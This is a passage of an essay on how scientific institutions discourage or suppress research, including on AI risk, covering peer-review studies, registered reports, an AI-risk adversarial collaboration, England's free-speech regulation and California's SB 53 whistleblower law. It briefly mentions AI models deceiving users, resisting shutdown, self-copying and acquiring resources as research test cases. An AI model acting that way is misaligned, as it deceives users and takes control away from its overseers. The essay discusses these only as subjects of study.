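### After a star scientist dies

Leading scientists can discourage rivals without rejecting any of their papers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened in the life sciences when an eminent researcher died early. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the field, so a change that follows a death is probably a result of it.

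After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published more. In the working-paper version of the study, which covered 452 deaths, these outsiders' output rose by 8.6 per cent on average. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive.

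An increase of 8.6 per cent is noticeable but modest, and most of the work outsiders did after the deaths would presumably have happened anyway. The study can't show why the other outsiders had stayed away. They may have feared hostile referees, or thought the star had already answered the interesting questions. The working paper mentions intellectual, social and financial barriers, and says outsiders moved only into fields less hostile to "foreign" ideas.

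If outsiders hold back in this way, counting rejected papers will miss most of the effect, because those outsiders never submit a paper. Cremer described something similar in existential-risk research, where senior people warned her not to criticise the movement's central figures. But her colleagues feared losing funding, while Azoulay's outsiders may only have been choosing a more promising subject.

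Journal editors seem to have less influence of this kind. Krieger, Myers and Stern (2025) found in *How Important Is Editorial Gatekeeping?* that editors' preference for work like their own explained little of what leading biomedical journals published. The journals' stated missions and the supply of and demand for research on each topic explained most of it.

### What researchers hold back

Self-censorship leaves few traces, so people who study it have to ask researchers about it. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities and found that informal pressures affected their work more than laws and regulations did. The researchers often learned that a subject was off limits only when someone, such as a politician, activist or colleague, objected to what they or others had published. Interviews with 41 people are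 good evidence of how self-censorship happens, but they cannot establish how common it is.

Al-Gharbi (2023), in *New paper explores censorship and self-censorship in science*, explains why it is hard to measure reliably how much of either occurs. An investigator would have to count studies that nobody published, statements that nobody made and debates that never took place. People also differ in what they call self-censorship. A researcher who drops a weak claim because a referee would object may describe that as fear or as good sense.

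The paper he was introducing, by Clark and colleagues, does not supply the missing figure. They called it a perspective and research agenda. It argues that scientists mostly censor each other for benevolent reasons, which is better supported as a description of motives than as an estimate of frequency. The blogger behind Why Evolution Is True, though sympathetic, complained in *Censorship in science a new paper and analysis* (2023) that it discusses only one concrete case, a journal's retraction of a paper, which the blogger blames on gender politics.

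If reviewers start to reject papers because they might cause harm, different reviewers are likely to reject different papers. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers.

Benevolent censorship could suppress reassuring claims about extinction as well as alarming ones. A referee might reject a reassuring paper because it could make people careless.

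### Whether scientists understate alarming forecasts

Climate forecasts can be compared with what later happened. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", and pointed to effects that scientists had underestimated, such as the rise in sea level. On this view, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a mild one. This can happen without anyone suppressing research, because researchers tone down their own forecasts to seem credible.

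Temperature forecasts don't fit this pattern. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed, four had predicted too much and three too little. After they corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences, 14 of the 17 agreed. If modellers had been systematically avoiding drama, most of the wrong projections should have been too low.

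Both findings could be true, since scientists may be more cautious about melting ice sheets, which they understand less well, than about average temperature. But anyone can support a claim of understatement by choosing forecasts that turned out too low. Sagan's prediction about the Kuwaiti oil fires overstated the harm. Anyone who assumed that the truth is usually worse than scientists admit would have been wrong about the fires, and no one can check that assumption for a forecast of human extinction.

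### Industry ties and separate camps

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers subjects somewhat closer to AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) looked for authors' links to technology companies in their affiliations, competing-interest declarations, funding statements and acknowledgments. It found such links in 20 per cent of papers, with an error range of 15 to 25 per cent, and the proportion had risen since 2020. The true share is probably higher, because authors decide what to disclose. Scientists, policy documents and the news media all cited or discussed papers with such links more than others.

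That extra attention could cause unfavourable findings to be overlooked even if nobody blocks them. The attention may also have an innocent cause, since companies have data and can run experiments that academics can't, which makes their research more interesting. To detect bias, we would need to know whether papers with industry links reach more favourable conclusions than similar papers without them.

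*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on natural-language processing research, defines a conflict of interest as a stake that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not they act on it. By this definition, any academic who also works for a company has one. The paper cites a study of 22 million articles across many disciplines, in which fewer than 5 per cent of authors with several affiliations belonged to both a university and a company. If 20 per cent is typical of prominent research on social media, researchers in that field probably have unusually close ties to the industry they study, though the two figures measure different things.

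Researchers may also neglect each other's conclusions because they belong to separate communities. In AI, safety researchers mostly study how to keep powerful systems under control, and ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination. Each group has accused the other of ignoring its work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined this separation by mapping who writes papers with whom. It covered 4,564 authors after excluding those with only one paper in the collection, who made up nearly four fifths of all authors and probably included many students and newcomers.

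The map deliberately leaves out citations, on the grounds that they are a noisy sign of how people received an idea. That is fair, but it means the map can't show how much the two groups cite each other. Researchers may read each other closely without ever writing together, and some citations only express disagreement. Even complete separation between the groups would be evidence of neglect at most. To find suppression, someone would have to compare how referees from one group score similar papers from both groups.

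None of these studies measures how often referees, funders or employers block findings about AI risk. Mahoney's method would suit part of the problem. An experimenter could write two versions of a paper about the same test of an AI model, one in which the model resists being switched off and one in which it complies, and randomly assign each machine-learning referee one version. Comparing referees who work for AI companies with those who don't would show whether an employer's interests affect reviews. The experiment would still miss papers that a company stopped before outside review and papers that researchers decided not to write.

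## How institutions can be held to account for rejecting research

Even if an experiment showed that referees favoured welcome results, an author whose paper they had already rejected would still need someone with the power to reopen the decision, and often nobody has that power. An editor answers to the publisher or learned society that appointed them, and referees are usually anonymous. A private foundation answers to its board, and a university answers to its governing body and, in some countries, to a regulator. A company's managers answer to its owners and, if they break employment law, to a court.

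Wrong rejections attract less attention than wrong acceptances. A journal that publishes a bad paper may have to retract it in public, but when it turns down a good one, the author usually sends it elsewhere. Editors therefore have more reason to fear accepting a bad paper than rejecting a good one.

### Appeals and published reviews

Most journals let an author appeal against a rejection by writing to the editor, usually to argue that a referee made a factual mistake. The editor or a colleague then looks at the file again and may consult another referee. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which sets standards for journals, expects its members to have an appeals procedure, but it does not overrule an editor's opinion of a paper.

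An appeal can correct an obvious error, such as a referee overlooking a table. It is much worse at detecting prejudice, because the person hearing it usually works for the same journal and looks at only one paper, while Martin's double standard test requires comparing how different papers were treated. A successful appeal is also weak evidence of prejudice, since the 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that new referees would overturn roughly one rejection in seven through ordinary disagreement.

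Outsiders can make the comparison if journals publish the reviews. *Nature* has done this automatically for new research papers since June 2025. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues, 2019) reports on a trial covering more than 18,000 reviews. Referees were about as willing to review as before and made similar recommendations, though only 8 per cent agreed to sign their reports. Publishing reviews therefore seems to do little harm, but the trial did not show that it makes referees fairer.

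*Nature* publishes reviews only of papers it accepts, so they can't show whether it wrongly rejected others. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, also publishes reviews of papers it rejects. Anyone could use them to compare how referees treated similar papers with opposite conclusions about the dangers of AI, although this might miss papers whose authors expected hostility and submitted elsewhere.

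### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Journals can more directly stop referees from reacting to a result by making them decide before there is one. In a registered report, a format the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before collecting any data. If the referees approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the researchers find. The referees then read the finished paper only to check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data. Under this system, Mahoney's referees could not have marked down a method because of its result.

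*An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess correctly 96 per cent of the time, so many disappointing results must have gone unpublished or changed in the analysis. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, which could explain part of the gap.

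Registered reports would suit tests of whether an AI model deceives its users, and machine-learning researchers tried a similar format at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020. Registered reports would not help with papers that argue from theory that AI will cause extinction, because these have no results to wait for and a referee can see the conclusion from the first page.

The format could also expose an employer's interference. A company would have to approve the plan before knowing whether the result would embarrass it. *Cortex*'s rules provide for a public notice if the company later withdraws the paper. But nobody can make a company submit its plans to a journal.

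### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what would count as evidence for each side. This makes it harder for the loser to object to the method afterwards.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed sharply about threats to humanity. It followed this up in April and May 2023 with a project on AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The "concerned" participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. They read and debated each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would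 be known by 2030 and would change somebody's mind about the risk by 2100.

At the end, the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation like METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

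It is easy to see why a good crux might achieve so little. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12 per cent would move to 2 per cent if an AI system passed this test, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of that. Then

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × b = 0.12%,

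so b, the estimate if no system passes, is about 0.02 per cent. Even the alarming answer would leave this sceptic at a tenth of the concerned group's figure.

As Koçak and colleagues note, FRI needed months of structured discussion to get this result. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article, presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The project was still useful, because participants committed to saying what would change their minds, and others can later check whether they kept their word. The groups were also closer about the distant future, a finding that the careers charity 80,000 Hours highlighted in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, compared with 40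 per cent for the concerned group.

The result is also relevant to claims of suppression, because someone can evidently reject the case for extinction from AI after hearing it in full. These participants spent weeks on the arguments and had no power over each other's careers, yet they still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. But FRI chose people who were willing to take part, and an institution that refuses to discuss a conclusion is unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

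### England's free-speech duties

Academics in England can now complain to a regulator about how their university has treated them. The UK Parliament's *Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023* requires universities to take "reasonably practicable" steps to secure lawful free speech. It defines academic freedom as the freedom to question received wisdom and put forward unpopular opinions without risking one's job, privileges or chances of promotion. Applicants for academic posts have similar protection. These duties came into force on 1 August 2025.

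In *Regulatory advice 24* (2025), the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates English higher education, says a university should not restrict a study because its conclusions conflict with the university's values. If a funder presses researchers to reach or avoid a particular result, the university may have to change or end the funding. The guidance includes an invented case in which an ethics committee lets a professor study police officers who tortured people, provided she does not interview any who trained at her own university. The committee's minutes give no reason for this condition, but emails show that staff were worried about the university's reputation. The OfS thinks the condition would probably break the law.

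The OfS also tells universities to record any decision that substantially affects free speech and to keep the record for outside review. This may be the most useful part of the guidance, since missing records are the main reason outsiders can't settle many of these disputes.

Since 1 September 2026, staff, job applicants and visiting speakers have been able to complain to the regulator for free. They must normally complete the university's own complaints procedure first, or wait 90 days after starting it (Office for Students, 2026). The regulator then decides whether the university more likely than not breached its duty. If the case depends on academic judgement, it may consult an expert, who could help it judge whether someone was punished for an opinion or for poor work. When it upholds a complaint, it can recommend compensation or, as *OfS launches freedom of speech complaints scheme*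 suggests, reinstating a research programme. It normally expects to name the university when it publishes the outcome.

The scheme has some large gaps. It does not accept anonymous complaints, and the OfS admits that it has no formal powers to protect whistleblowers. The OfS can make recommendations, but it cannot impose fines for breaches of the Act until April 2027. Times Higher Education's *OfS free speech complaints scheme to start in September* puts the maximum fine at £500,000 or 2 per cent of a university's income, whichever is higher. The Act's right to sue has never come into force, and the government said in April 2026 that it meant to repeal it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026).

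The regulator lost its largest case under earlier rules. The philosopher Kathleen Stock resigned from the University of Sussex in 2021 after students protested against her views on sex and gender. The OfS investigated for three and a half years and fined the university £585,000, mainly over its policy on trans and non-binary equality. The High Court quashed the fine in *The University of Sussex v The Office for Students* (2026). Mondaq's *R (University Of Sussex) v Office For Students* explains that the regulator had treated any rule that might catch lawful speech as a breach, and had confused the risk of disciplinary proceedings with the risk of losing one's job. The court also found that the regulator had appeared biased and had prejudged the matter. The judge did not decide whether Sussex had treated Stock fairly.

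There is little evidence yet that the duties help researchers. In *OfS responds to University of Sussex judgment*, the Office for Students says a dozen institutions changed their policies after its investigation. That suggests universities respond to the threat of a fine, but it doesn't show that academics now speak more freely. Arif Ahmed, the Office's director for free speech, said in November 2026 that the regulator was still working out how to measure this (*OfS looking at ways to test if free speech changes are working*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

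### Legal protection for AI company staff

Whistleblower law is the main protection at companies, where none of the above applies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It bans developers of these systems from using contracts or policies to stop staff from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Staff need "reasonable cause" for what they report. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or an authorised investigator inside the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

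The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee is protected for reporting a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. It isn't clear who counts as covered. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

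The threshold for whistleblower protection under California's SB 53 is high, at about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* cites the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who would have preferred to protect anyone who reports in good faith. SB 53 applies that easier standard only to the anonymous internal channel that large developers must set up. Developers must send monthly updates on their investigation to anyone who uses this channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not covering dangers from lawful federal activity.

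SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to deal with the difficulty of proving motive. A covered employee has to show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the employer's decision to punish them. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A company with good records of how it treats similar offences could meet this standard, so the law gives employers a reason to keep the evidence that a double standard test needs. But the law is new, and there is little evidence of how courts will apply it.

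Apparently, no equivalent federal law existed by late 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not seem to have passed it. Older federal laws protect people who report particular offences, such as fraud against investors, so they might protect someone who reports that a company lied to its shareholders about safety. They offer little protection to someone who reports a danger that no law forbids.

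From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive is broader than SB 53 in some ways, because it covers contractors and job applicants, and protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act on their report. But it protects only people who report breaches of the law, while SB 53 also protects some staff who report dangers that break no law.

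### When a claim of suppression protects bad work

People whose work deserved to be rejected can use these remedies too, and some of them have powerful backers. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how American tobacco companies, faced in the 1950s with evidence that smoking causes cancer, paid for research into other causes of cancer and pressed journalists to report both sides. The companies only needed to keep the argument going, because governments are slow to act while experts seem to disagree. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. Frederick Seitz, who had run a research programme for a tobacco company, later became the first chairman of the George C. Marshall Institute, which defended Reagan's missile shield and then questioned the evidence for global warming.

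A complaint of suppression is useful to a campaign that manufactures doubt, because the campaign can present the rejection of a weak paper as further evidence that scientists are divided. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* adds that such criticism can encourage bad intellectual habits in people who work around it.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, tried to say when dissent harms knowledge instead of improving it. Let H be the hypothesis the dissenters reject. "Producer risks" are the costs to an industry if people wrongly accept H, such as needless regulation. "Public risks" are the costs to everyone else if people wrongly reject it. Dissent is harmful, on their account, if it meets four conditions together:

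1. Wrongly rejecting H would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks the field's conventional standards, such as its rules on how strong a result must be.
3. The dissenters refuse to tolerate producer risks, at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other kinds of dissent may also do harm.

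The dispute over passive smoking is a good test. Here H is the claim that other people's tobacco smoke damages health. Wrongly rejecting H would leave many people exposed to smoke that can kill them, which meets the first condition. Tobacco companies' long campaign against restrictions is good evidence that the third is met. Wrongly accepting H would reduce the companies' sales, while wrongly rejecting it would mostly hurt non-smokers, which meets the fourth.

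The second condition is harder to establish. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 such articles. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. After controlling for article quality and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that only industry links were associated with that conclusion. The pattern is damning, but it appears only across many articles. A referee reading one of them might have found no broken standard, and some of the 39 had authors with no known links to the industry.

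In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no such criteria can reliably identify harmful dissent. Bad faith is hard to prove, and a person with a bad motive may still be right. Scientists disagree about which standards apply, especially in new fields. Reasonable people also disagree about how severe a consequence is and who should bear which risks, since these are partly questions of value. If institutions acted on the criteria anyway, they would sometimes punish legitimate critics and frighten others into silence. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it would be better to address the reasons the public distrusts scientists.

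Rössler's warning about black holes shows another difficulty. If H is the claim that the collider is safe, wrongly rejecting H would deprive physicists of an experiment but would not severely harm the public. Biddle and Leuschner's account therefore does not count his paper as harmful, however poor it was. For AI, whether the first condition, severe consequences, is met depends on the question in dispute. Someone who wrongly dismisses a risk of extinction clearly meets it. Whether someone who wrongly predicts extinction meets it depends on how much people would lose by stopping AI, and optimists who expect AI to cure diseases think the loss would be great.

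*On epistemically detrimental dissent* proposes a simpler test, which is whether someone produces skewed science and spreads it effectively to the public. It argues that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be detrimental. The test fits the tobacco campaign well, but somebody still has to decide which science is skewed.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection is a strong argument against using these criteria to reject a paper or dismiss its author, but a weaker one against requiring researchers to disclose who paid them. Disclosure doesn't silence anyone, and it lets others look for patterns like the one Barnes and Bero found.

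### Which disputes these remedies could reach

Adversarial collaboration would suit the dispute over how much soot a burning city sends into the stratosphere. Both groups have models, and the National Academies have proposed that they run the same scenarios, which is close to a joint study. It might also have helped in the 1960s if Minsky and Rosenblatt had agreed on what a multilayer network had to do to justify funding, though they would still have lacked a method for training one.

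England's complaints scheme could cover a dispute like the one over the Future of Humanity Institute. The OfS can't consider the 2020 hiring freeze, because it reviews only what universities have done since September 2026. If Oxford imposed a similar freeze today, staff could complain that it had stopped their research, and the OfS could ask how the university had made the decision. Their complaint would fail if the records showed that the only reason was a shortage of administrators in the faculty. The shunning of Dreyfus at MIT would probably fall outside such a law even if it had happened in England, because his colleagues' refusal to eat with him did not cost him his job.

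None of these remedies would have helped Cremer and Kemp much. Their reviewers were giving informal advice, and the funder they feared had apparently threatened nobody. The English guidance tells universities to resist pressure from a funder, but they can hardly resist pressure that a director only imagines. Outsiders such as funnyfranco have even less recourse, because they have no employer to complain about and forum users are free to ignore them.

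The law protects people at technology companies who warn the authorities, but it does little for research. Gebru's paper concerned biased data and carbon emissions, and OpenAI's economists studied jobs. Both subjects fall far below SB 53's threshold. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 worked on dangers that might well qualify. But SB 53 doesn't list METR or Redwood Research among those to whom staff may report, so it would probably not protect the researchers' conversations with outside specialists. They would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI punished them for warning their own managers.
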